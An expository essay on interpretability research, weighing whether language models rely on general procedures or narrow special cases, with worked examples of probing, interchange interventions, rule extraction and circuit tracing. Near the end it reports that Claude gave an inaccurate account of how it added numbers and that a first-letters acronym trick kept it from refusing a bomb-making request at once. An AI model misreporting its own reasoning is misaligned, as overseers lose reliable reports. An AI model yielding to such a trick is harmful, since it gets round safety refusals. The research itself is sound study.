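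This is an advantage over hand-written rules, but the network extends a new fact to similar animals regardless of why the fact is true. If the chimpanzees liked onions only because a keeper had trained them to, a person who knew this would not expect gorillas to like them too. To make the same distinction, the network would need to have learned what the training implies, as well as which apes resemble each other. A network can therefore generalise flexibly and still have shallow knowledge.

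Hinton and colleagues also described a drawback. In their account, recalling something means building the pattern that best fits the available cues, so there is no sharp line between a real memory and a plausible reconstruction. A network can settle on a pattern it has never stored because several stored patterns together make it likely. The edited model's output that Pierre Curie had invented the first vaccine resembles this kind of error.

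Paul Smolensky's 1988 article *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* made a stronger claim about rules, which Cheng summarises as saying that an intuitive processor has no complete description in terms of symbols because each unit's activity depends on all the others. The tree result does not contradict this, because a converted tree tests weighted sums of the inputs, and a typical test need not correspond to any concept a person would name.

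### Damaged units and unusual inputs

Connectionists hoped that their networks would show *graceful degradation*, meaning that performance would decline gradually instead of collapsing. Some of the evidence for this concerns damage to the network itself, so it doesn't necessarily show that the network is less brittle. Suppose each concept is a pattern over 1,000 units and ten units fail. The other 990 still carry most of the pattern, so the network may become slightly less accurate on many questions without losing any concept completely. If each concept had its own unit, the same damage would remove ten concepts.

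A network's tolerance of damage does not show how it will handle an unusual case when intact. The programs Lenat and Feigenbaum described failed suddenly at the limits of their knowledge, even though all their rules were undamaged.

McClelland and colleagues apply the term to mistakes in the input, which is closer to the problem of brittleness. Their example is a network that stores the details of 27 members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Given "a Shark in his 20s", it retrieves Ken, the only person who fits. If a longer description contains one wrong detail, the network usually still retrieves the right person, because he remains the closest match. It does this without distributed representations, since each gang member has a separate unit. When the researchers removed the fact that Lance was a burglar, the network filled it in from similar members, though they note that such guesses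 can be wrong.

The same mechanism causes trouble when an odd detail is correct. If someone describes a man who belongs to neither gang, the network still favours the member who resembles him most. It cannot distinguish a mistake it should ignore from a detail that matters more than the rest of the description. GPT-4o may have done something similar with Schrödinger's dead cat. If so, part of what lets a language model understand a question with typing errors also makes it miss a deliberate change to a familiar question.

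*Perspectives in Memory Research* (1988) gives a more careful version of the connectionist promise, that a network can generalise to new inputs that are similar to stored patterns. But some inputs, such as the dead cat, resemble a stored case and need a different answer, and then the similarity causes the error.

### Cheng's proof

Cheng argues by contradiction that no complete set of rules could capture what makes language models valuable. Suppose someone could fully explain a language model, which he takes to mean giving human-readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input. Those rules would be equivalent to an expert system. But expert systems have historically proved strictly weaker than language models, so the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

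Cheng's argument uses "expert system" in two senses. He says that a complete set of rules would be an expert system, which makes the term cover any set of rules, however large, but his evidence that expert systems are weaker comes from the ones people actually built. The weakness of those systems doesn't show that a much larger set of rules would also be weak. Even Cyc's tens of millions of assertions are very few compared with the 10⁴⁷ rules in the table of ten-token prompts.

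That table is also a counterexample, because it is a set of individually readable rules that gives exactly the model's most probable next token for those prompts. Cheng could reply that nobody can read 10⁴⁷ rules, so the set as a whole is not human-readable. The proof would then hold, but only because of the number of rules, and Cheng explicitly rejects that explanation. He says that no number of discrete rules can capture expertise because its variables are "continuously coupled", meaning that the best value of each depends on all the others.

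But a rule can contain a formula. "If x is above 1, output 2 − x" covers infinitely many values of x, and a longer formula could calculate the best angle for a knife from the width of the gap, the force of the cut and the wear on the blade. MYCIN already used a formula to combine the certainty factors of its rules. Even rules without formulas can approximate a smooth relationship. Cheng lists seven variables that affect the butcher's cut. If each were divided into ten levels, ten million rules would cover every combination, and with 100 levels it would take 10¹⁴. Nobody could write that many rules by hand, but they could still approximate the relationship.

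Language models run on digital computers, which store every weight with limited precision and follow explicit instructions to multiply and add. A discrete system is therefore already reproducing any continuous coupling the models have.

Expert systems are also not always weaker than language models at narrow tasks. DXplain did at least as well at diagnosis as the 2024 version of GPT-4. And even if no set of rules could describe everything a model does, this would not show that the behavior the rules miss is the valuable part. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic became useful when it learned a general procedure that people can describe in a sentence.

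Cheng also considers whether a larger system could explain a language model, but objects that the larger system would then need explaining too. Small networks, at least, can avoid this regress, because the program that Monke and colleagues use to turn a network into a tree follows a published procedure with a mathematical proof and needs no further system to explain it.

A more modest version of Cheng's thesis is easier to defend. He cites a 2025 theorem from *The Limits of AI Explainability* that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. People can understand only fairly simple explanations, so they should expect exceptions to any explanation of a large model that they can follow. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still worth having. The theorem, as he reports it, does not establish how common the exceptions are or whether they matter.

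The weakness of the expert systems of the 1980s therefore reflects what people could write down with the time and methods they had, not a limit on all sets of rules. A vast set of rules that a machine derived from a language model could be as capable as the model, but it would make the same mistakes. For example, an exact copy of GPT-4o in if-then rules would still give a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 50 per cent chance of being alive.

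## What interpretability would need to show

A copy of GPT-4o written as if-then rules would give the same answers as the original. Interpretability researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether it uses a general procedure or many narrow tests for special cases. A language model that relied on special cases would probably be brittle for much the same reason as an expert system, because it would have nothing to apply when no test fitted the input.

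### What each procedure predicts

There are 1,000 sums of three single digits, such as (3 + 4) + 2. A network could store a separate answer for each one, or it could work out 3 + 4 and then add 2 to the result.

The network that works in steps should have the same internal state for 7 whether the problem begins with 3 + 4, 5 + 2 or 7 + 0, and the next step should use that state in the same way each time. The network with 1,000 stored answers has no such state, because it goes straight from three digits to an answer.

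The networks also grow at different rates. Suppose the stepwise network stores each step as a small table. It needs 100 entries for the first addition and 190 for the second, because the first sum can be anything from 0 to 18. If the problems have a fourth digit, it needs another 280 entries, for a total of 570. The network that stores whole answers grows from 1,000 entries to 10,000.

Damage also affects the two networks differently. Deleting one answer from the network that stores them spoils only that sum. Deleting the stepwise network's entry for 3 + 4 spoils ten sums, one for each possible last digit, and cutting the connection that carries the first step's result to the second step spoils nearly every sum.

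Finally, someone who finds that the stepwise network stores 3 + 4 as 8 can predict, before running it, that its answers to all ten sums beginning with 3 + 4 will be one too high. Finding a wrong entry in the list of 1,000 answers gives no reason to expect any other mistake.

Real networks are unlikely to match either description exactly. The stepwise network has a general method for three-digit sums, but it looks up sums of single digits, such as 3 + 4, in a table of special cases. A narrow test can also cover more than one problem. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which attributes language models' arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", links one unit to answers that match the pattern 005 or lie between 4 and 6. A network could combine hundreds of such units, each making some answers more probable. Removing one unit might then slightly weaken many answers instead of deleting a single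 answer, so researchers need several kinds of evidence to choose between the hypotheses.

### Probing and ablation

Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read facts from their models' internal states. To look for the intermediate sum, a researcher would run the network on many problems, record its internal state each time, and train a probe to predict the sum of the first two digits from those records.

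If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. A probe can output 7 from a state that contains only the 3 and the 4, because it can add them itself. Even a linear probe, which only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, can do this. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) found that probes could detect the relevant information almost everywhere in the networks it studied, but interventions showed that the networks used it in only a few places.

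Researchers have tried to allow for the probe's own abilities, for example by checking how much it can memorise or measuring how complex it must be to succeed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) says the field never settled how to do this.

Ablation gives stronger evidence. Researchers remove part of the network, for instance by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, and measure how much performance falls. A large fall shows that the part matters, but not what it does. A car can't be driven without its ignition fuse, even though the fuse plays no part in steering. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* similarly objects that a single importance score does not reveal a part's role.

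A list of the problems a network gets wrong is more informative than the overall fall in accuracy. Suppose removing a few units makes a network fail on 80 of the 1,000 sums. If the failures are all sums whose first two digits add to 7, the units probably help represent 7. If the failures have nothing in common, the units more likely belong to several unrelated special cases.

Ablation can understate or overstate how much a network depends on a part. When two parts do the same job, removing either one may change very little. Removing units may also put the network in a state it never enters in normal use, so it might fail because the state is unusual and not because it needed those units.

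### Swapping internal states

An interchange intervention replaces an internal state with the state that the same network had on a different input. Suppose researchers think a certain group of units holds the first sum in (3 + 4) + 2. They run the network on (5 + 1) + 2 and copy the state of those units, which should represent 6. Then they run the network on (3 + 4) + 2 and replace the state for 7 with the copied one. If they are right about the units, the network should answer 6 + 2 = 8 instead of 9.

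These numbers make a flawed test because (5 + 1) + 2 also equals 8, so the network would give the same response if the units held the finished answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses a better example, in which the first sum from (4 + 5) + 6 replaces the one in (1 + 2) + 3. The predicted answer is 9 + 3 = 12. The original problems have the answers 15 and 6, so a 12 is hard to explain unless the network stores the first sum in those units and then adds the last number.

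*Interchange accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output. It can differ from ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right output for all four combinations. The paper compares this network with an algorithm that computes two intermediate values. Each combination can receive a state from any of the four, which makes 16 pairs, or 32 swaps for the two values. Six swaps gave the wrong output, so the interchange accuracy was 26/32, or 81.25 per cent. Further training on the swaps raised it to 100 per cent, so the network then matched the algorithm internally, although its outputs for the four combinations had not changed.

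In a distributed representation, the units that carry the first sum also carry other information, so copying whole units would change both. Suppose the total activity of two units represents the first sum and the difference between them represents something else. The units have activities of 5 and 2 on the original problem, for a total of 7, and 2 and 4 on the other problem, for a total of 6. To change the total to 6 and keep the original difference of 3, researchers have to set the units to 4.5 and 1.5. Copying only the first unit would give a total of 4, and copying only the second would give 9.

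*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) finds such combinations automatically. Its method, distributed alignment search, learns a matrix Q that picks out the part of the state to swap:

new state = (I − QᵀQ) · original state + QᵀQ · other state

The first term keeps everything outside the chosen part, and the second adds the replacement. Researchers adjust Q until the swaps give the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts, then measure interchange accuracy on new pairs of inputs.

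Perfect scores are unlikely for networks that have learned complex tasks, so researchers treat interchange accuracy as a matter of degree. A score of 90 per cent could mean that the network uses the intermediate sum slightly unreliably on every problem, or that it uses the sum perfectly on nine-tenths of them and has special cases for the rest. As with ablation, researchers can tell these apart by looking at which swaps fail. They should also make the 6 in several ways, from 4 + 2 as well as 5 + 1, and put it into problems with different last digits, because a general procedure should pass all of these tests.

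MYCIN would have passed a test like this. If someone had copied a shared intermediate conclusion, such as whether the patient was immunosuppressed, from one patient's record to another's, the program would have changed its advice exactly as its rules predict. So a system can reuse intermediate results and still lack the reasons behind its answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) says that researchers may call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network if the two match causally under a particular alignment, or pairing of the algorithm's variables with parts of the network. The choice of algorithm therefore matters. To show that a language model understands the tetracycline rule, researchers would need to find internal states that represent the harm to the child's teeth and the danger of the infection. Replacing the state for a mild infection with one for a deadly infection should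 then make the model willing to prescribe the drug when nothing else would work.

### Extracting rules

Researchers were turning networks into readable rules long before language models. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that fits a small decision tree to a trained network. The tree only approximates the network, unlike the exact but enormous trees that Aytekin described.

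TREPAN gives the network cases to classify and builds a decision tree that sorts them in the same way, without using the network's weights. A program that learns a tree from a fixed set of examples has few left near the bottom, because each test divides them further. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that satisfy all the tests so far and having the network classify them, so it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each test.

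TREPAN extends the tree at the branch where doing so could remove the most disagreement with the network. It scores each branch by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree. For example, a branch that 20 per cent of cases reach, with 10 per cent disagreement, scores 0.02. A branch that 5 per cent reach, with 50 per cent disagreement, scores 0.025, so TREPAN extends it first. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 tests so that people could read it.

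They measured *fidelity*, the percentage of test cases on which the tree and the network agree, whether or not they are right.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Recognising promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Finding protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Classifying voting records from Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

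A standard program that learned a tree directly from the heart-disease data was right only 71.0 per cent of the time, so deriving the tree from the network clearly helped. But an accurate tree does not necessarily describe the network well. On promoters, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, the tree agreed with the correct answer more often than it agreed with the network.

Even a tree with very high fidelity may not show what the network does on unfamiliar cases, because the test cases came from the same collections as the training examples. If unusual patients make up 1 per cent of the test cases, a tree could disagree with the network about every one of them and still have 99 per cent fidelity. TREPAN's invented cases do not solve this problem, because the program chooses each feature's value separately, according to how common that value was in training. The combinations may be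 new, but most of the individual values are familiar.

Fidelity also doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. The stepwise network and the network with 1,000 stored answers give the same answer to every sum, so TREPAN could fit the same tree to both.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used the weights as well. It studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. Each of the model's attention layers contains several heads, which work in parallel to bring information from earlier words to the current one. The researchers described each head's inputs and outputs with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a long dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few of them.

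People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Friedman and colleagues instead calculated which pairs of input features would activate an attention head's output feature, using two scores for each pair. The attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current word draws attention to a feature at an earlier word, and the value score measures how much the earlier feature then raises or lowers the output feature. When both scores are positive, the pair forms a *skip-gram rule*. For example, one output feature becomes active at "then" if "If" appeared earlier.

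Other rules depend on something being absent. One feature normally becomes active at the end of a web address, when "com" follows "://". But "com" attends more to the word "twitter" than to "://" (scores of 0.097 and 0.079). Because a head's total attention is fixed, "twitter" takes some of it away from "://", and "twitter" also has a slightly negative value score, so the feature stays inactive on Twitter addresses. A few features followed counting rules, including one that was more active when "games" had appeared several times.

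Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features. Friedman and colleagues cut these to 10,000 by taking the 100 earlier-word features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers.

This method would produce a list of rules for any network, even the one that adds step by step, so a list of 100 rules doesn't show that a network uses a special-case procedure. The content of the rules is more informative, since a rule about Canadian cities covers more cases than separate rules for Toronto and Vancouver. Researchers could also check whether a network needs many more rules as the range of cases grows.

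Friedman and colleagues tested their rules mainly on texts that activated a feature very strongly and on random texts that did not activate it. They acknowledge that random texts rarely resemble the positive examples, so the test seldom catches a rule that applies too widely. A rule that the feature responds to every web address would do well on this test despite being wrong about Twitter. Such exceptions are fairly common. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained a feature that drew attention away. When the researchers added a word that did this to the start of a text, the output feature became less active, and more copies weakened it further.

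### Predicting errors on new inputs

If researchers understand how a network produces its right answers, they should be able to predict when it will go wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model from 2024.

In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to work out who received something. If a text introduces Juana and Kristi and then says that Kristi gave a mango to someone, the model should answer "Juana". Earlier research had found that models solve this partly by recording whether the repeated name came first or second. Huang and colleagues took the internal state that should hold this position when the model reads a new text, and copied it into the model's runs on several texts that it already answered correctly. If those answers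 changed as the position implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new text correctly.

They then made the texts less familiar, for example by using names from another language, which lowered the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 per cent. They scored each prediction method by the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the foreign names, predictions based on the swaps scored 0.997, and those based on the model's own confidence scored 0.767.

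In another task, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell within a given range. A probe that Huang and colleagues trained to recognise right answers scored 0.955 on familiar questions but 0.627 when they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. The best version of the swapping method scored 0.856 on the changed questions. Many internal signals correlate with right answers on familiar inputs, but those the model actually uses are more likely to remain informative when the inputs change. Across five tasks, each altered in two ways, swapping gave the best predictions in eight of the ten tests.

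Swapping was less useful for tasks that rely mostly on memorised facts. On a broad multiple-choice exam, it did no better than the model's confidence on familiar questions. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions about international law and abstract algebra have little in common apart from their format, so researchers know only a small part of how the model answers them. If a model used special cases, it would be hard to find a shared step to check. But a poor result could also mean that researchers had not yet found the right step.

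High interchange accuracy does not guarantee that a state will predict mistakes well either. Some states in the early layers affected the output exactly as expected but were poor predictors of mistakes, probably because the model computes them correctly even when it goes wrong later. Reasoning can fail at any step, so researchers have to check the later steps too.

The method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but it still requires running the model on each new input. Researchers would have better evidence of understanding if they could examine the mechanism, predict a kind of question that the model will get wrong, and only then ask it. The stepwise network that stored 3 + 4 as 8 would allow such a prediction.

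### When the mapping does the work

Distributed alignment search looks for a part of a network that behaves as a given algorithm predicts, and it can nearly always find one if the mapping between the network and the algorithm is flexible enough. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the same task.

The proof assumes that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. A very flexible mapping can then identify the input from the network's state and look up the algorithm's intermediate value for that input. After a swap, it can choose whichever internal state makes the rest of the network produce the required output. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to be able to produce each possible answer. The proof also assumes that the network solves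 the task, but the accompanying experiments suggest that even this is unnecessary in practice.

They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the same kind of task as Huang and colleagues, about who received something. With flexible mappings, they achieved 100 per cent interchange accuracy on untrained models with random weights. In a model with 410 million weights, the most flexible mapping worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model began to learn the task only at about step 3,000.

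One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as the matrix Q. These matched the algorithm almost perfectly only when the model had finished training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. The restriction makes sense if networks store the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks, an older design, can do so. This is limited evidence, because most researchers search with linear methods, which would probably miss a non-linear variable. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that the mapping may have learned part of the task.

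Testing the mapping on new material is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. A mapping that works only for the names it was trained on is a special-case procedure, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search does equally well there, they should not conclude that the trained network uses the algorithm.

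Feature dictionaries cause a different problem. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal state as

state = sum of active features + remainder

Friedman and colleagues leave the remainder out of their analysis. This does little harm if the remainder is noise, but it may contain information the network uses, such as patterns too rare for the dictionary to have learned. The autoencoder learns from ordinary text, so the remainder could well be larger on unusual inputs. The rules would then be least reliable on the cases that matter for brittleness. Researchers could test both possibilities by measuring the remainder on familiar and altered questions, and by removing it to see which answers change.

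A dictionary can also divide concepts too finely. It might split a single feature for web addresses into one for Twitter addresses and another for all the rest. A general procedure that used web addresses would then look like a collection of special cases. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with dictionaries of different sizes and seeing whether the apparent number of special cases depends mainly on the dictionary.

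### Findings that would favour each hypothesis

A model might use a general procedure for addition and special cases for diagnosis, so researchers would have to test each kind of task separately. For a given task, these findings together would favour a special-case procedure:

- Probes can read an intermediate result, but swapping it rarely changes the answer as predicted.
- Swaps work between problems with similar wording or numbers and fail between others that need the same intermediate result.
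- The number of active parts or rules keeps rising almost as fast as the range of cases, whichever dictionary the researchers use.
- Removing a small part spoils a few inputs that share surface features, while related problems survive.
- The model fails on new inputs that match none of the narrow tests, and researchers can name some of these inputs beforehand.

These findings together would favour a general procedure:

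- The same internal state represents an intermediate result however the problem produces it, and later steps use it in the same way.
- Interchange accuracy stays high with numbers, names and wordings that the researchers did not use to find the mapping, and the same search fails on a network with random weights.
- The model handles a wider range of cases with few additional parts.
- Removing or altering one step affects the whole class of problems that need it, and leaves other abilities mostly intact.
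- The known steps account for most of the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, including its mistakes, without a large contribution from the remainder.

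## What has been found inside language models

Researchers have examined addition more closely than most abilities of neural networks, partly because they can test every problem in a range.

### A small network that learned to add

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) still gives the clearest example of a general procedure, in a small network that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained the network, a one-layer transformer, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

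Someone could do these sums by turning a dial with 113 positions, first by 100 places and then by 50 more, and reading off where the pointer stops. The network does the equivalent with sines and cosines. If w is the angle for one hour, the network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

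On an ordinary dial, 36 and 38 would score almost as highly as 37. The network adds up the scores from five dials, which turn by different amounts for each hour. One turns 41/113 of a circle, which puts 37 and 38 far apart. On this dial, 37 and 48 score almost the same, because 11 hours bring the pointer nearly back to where it started. But another dial turns 14/113 of a circle for each hour, which puts those two far apart. Only the correct answer scores highly on all five dials.

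Removing any one of these dials from the network's output made its predictions much worse, and removing all of them made the predictions no better than chance. Removing everything else slightly improved the predictions. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units in the feed-forward layer with the values their formulas predicted, and accuracy did not change. The same few steps therefore account for the network's answers to all the sums, including the 70 per cent it never trained on, as expected of a general procedure.

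The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes it built the dials, but it still did badly on new sums until it started to lose the memorised answers. For much of that time, the network contained a general procedure that its test scores did not reflect. The shift from memorised answers to the dials depended on a training rule that keeps pushing weights towards zero, which favours the dials because they need smaller weights. Without that rule or something similar, the network never learned to handle new sums.

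Training settings can also change which procedure a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different settings produced different kinds of mechanism for this task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the dials emerge from random starting weights, but in two-layer networks, which are simpler than any language model.

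### Addition in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that four language models had no general procedure for arithmetic. They studied two versions of Llama 3 and the older GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. For each of the four basic operations, they picked out the 3,200 units in the smaller Llama that most affected the answer, and found that 91 per cent matched a simple pattern. One unit, for example, becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more probable. For 226 − 68, many such units each add a little support for 158, and together they make it the model's answer.

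The researchers tested this by removing all the units of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on problems that matched the type, and by less on other problems. Removing the units relevant to a particular problem lowered accuracy more. In Pythia, removing 25 such units per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

If these units worked like the rules of an expert system, the model should fail on problems that too few of them cover. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that the ones it got wrong had more relevant units on average, but together those units gave the correct answer slightly less support. So the errors came from weak support rather than gaps in coverage, at least for numbers small enough for the model to read as single tokens.

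In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reached a very different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested each model on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. Llama answered 98.0 per cent correctly, GPT-J 80.5 per cent and Pythia 77.2 per cent.

According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the models represent each number as a position on a line and on four dials. The line gives the number's rough size, and the dials repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together, the line and dials form a kind of helix. For 36 + 59, the dial that repeats every 10 moves from 6 to 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. The dial that repeats every 100 moves to 95, and the position on the line distinguishes 95 from 195.

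The researchers tested the helix by running a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then replacing the internal state for that number with the helix for the right one. The table shows how much this raised GPT-J's score for the correct answer, compared with inserting the model's actual state for the right number or a polynomial with as many terms as the helix.

| Problem | Actual state | Helix | Polynomial |
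|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix does nearly as well as the actual state for addition and subtraction, but no better than the polynomial for division. Even in the last row, where the model only has to repeat *a*, the helix leaves out a good deal of what the model uses. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no useful effect, so the original helix probably doesn't fit just because it is flexible.

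In GPT-J, attention copies both numbers to the end of the prompt, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out how layers 14 to 18 do the addition itself, the step from the two original helices to the new one. They suspect that these layers use the same trigonometric formulas as the clock network.

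The third account, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), is about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other looks up the last digit of the sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, which is 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, rather than the method it had used.

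The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic questions. The entry became active in a list of references just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

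### Whether these accounts conflict

"Bag of heuristics" and "trigonometry" partly describe the same thing at different levels. Suppose a unit becomes active whenever the ten-place dial for the sum points to 5. Someone who studied only that unit would record a narrow rule, "the answer ends in 5", while someone who studied many units together would see a dial. Claude's last-digit path could be a third description of the same arrangement, although nobody has shown that Claude uses a helix. Both studies of smaller models examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain their disagreement.

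Nikankin and colleagues still disagree with Kantamneni and Tegmark about whether the model computes the sum before using it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of units that each support some answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a shared intermediate result, which is one of the signs of a general procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark's swaps support their account fairly well for GPT-J, where a helix for the sum with only nine terms reproduces much of the effect of the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1, the most accurate of their models, and they accept that the clock method may be one of several running at once.

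The *Polymer* example is the best evidence that the step is general, because Claude used the same step in a problem with a different format and subject, and changing it had the expected effect. The step is an entry in a table of single-digit sums. Claude is therefore much more like the hypothetical network that stored small tables and reused them at each stage than like a network that stores every answer.

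These results don't show that the models can add numbers of any length. The helix tests for addition all used numbers below 100, and GPT-J appears to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently. Many models also split long numbers into several tokens, so they would need another method to combine the pieces.

### Reaching Austin through Texas

Lindsey's team studied Claude by building a simplified copy with 30 million features, tracing which features led to an answer, and then changing those features in the real model. The method, explained in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, gave the team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. A computation with a few clear steps is much easier to diagram than one with hundreds of small tests, so the published examples may well make the model look more orderly than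 it is.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found evidence that Claude both worked out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step process, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The memorised link operated in parallel.

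To check that the Texas step mattered, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had identified from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the features for Dallas made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing those for naming a capital made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. Some swaps involving places that are not American states also worked, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

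This is close to what we would expect if the model used a general procedure. The model represents the intermediate result internally, and when researchers replace it with another state, the next step uses the replacement. But they tested only a few places and did not report how often such swaps succeed across a larger set, such as all 50 states. The shortcut makes it harder to judge how general the procedure is, because a model might get Dallas right through the two steps and another city right only from memory.

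Models can also store both facts but fail to connect them. Lindsey and colleagues cite work in which the first fact became available so late in the network that the remaining layers lacked the machinery to look up the second. This resembles the problem with invented university subjects, where the models could compare two people only after writing the subjects down.

In one case the researchers found no intermediate result. They asked Claude to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude wrote the word correctly, but it produced each letter separately and had no internal representation of the whole word until it had written it. This is one reason it did not refuse the request immediately. The same model can therefore combine information in one task but not in another that looks just as simple.

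### A diagnosis the prompt doesn't mention

In their main medical example, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the answer was "visual disturbances".

These are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never named the condition, but the features that normally respond to discussions of it were active. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

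So Claude's question depended on a diagnosis it had not written down, and a competing diagnosis replaced it when the researchers removed it. A simple list of symptoms and replies would not respond like this. But the experiment does not show that Claude used causal knowledge of the disease. INTERNIST-1 also inferred a disease from findings and then predicted other findings from the disease, yet it confused a cause of encephalopathy with an effect. To test for causal knowledge, researchers would need to change something about how the disease develops, such as the order of events, and see whether Claude's internal states changed in the right way.

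Other cases were harder to interpret. In one, a 45-year-old man had swollen ankles and a month of increasing tiredness and breathlessness, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain. The swollen ankles helped activate features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. Features for a sudden blockage of the heart's blood supply also contributed to the suggestion, but they were only weakly connected to the listed symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish the two conditions, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had chosen the question for that reason. They think the model uses many heuristics in parallel, only some of them clinically sound.

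### How a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Claude also has a mechanism for declining questions. Lindsey and colleagues gave it an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Claude replied that it could not find a record of him. The features that lead to this kind of reply are active by default in a conversation. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them, so Claude answers "basketball".

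When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude named apparently random sports for Batkin, including chess. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty. Unexpectedly, activating the features for unknown names did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with the model's normal activity, so the researchers think they found only part of the mechanism.

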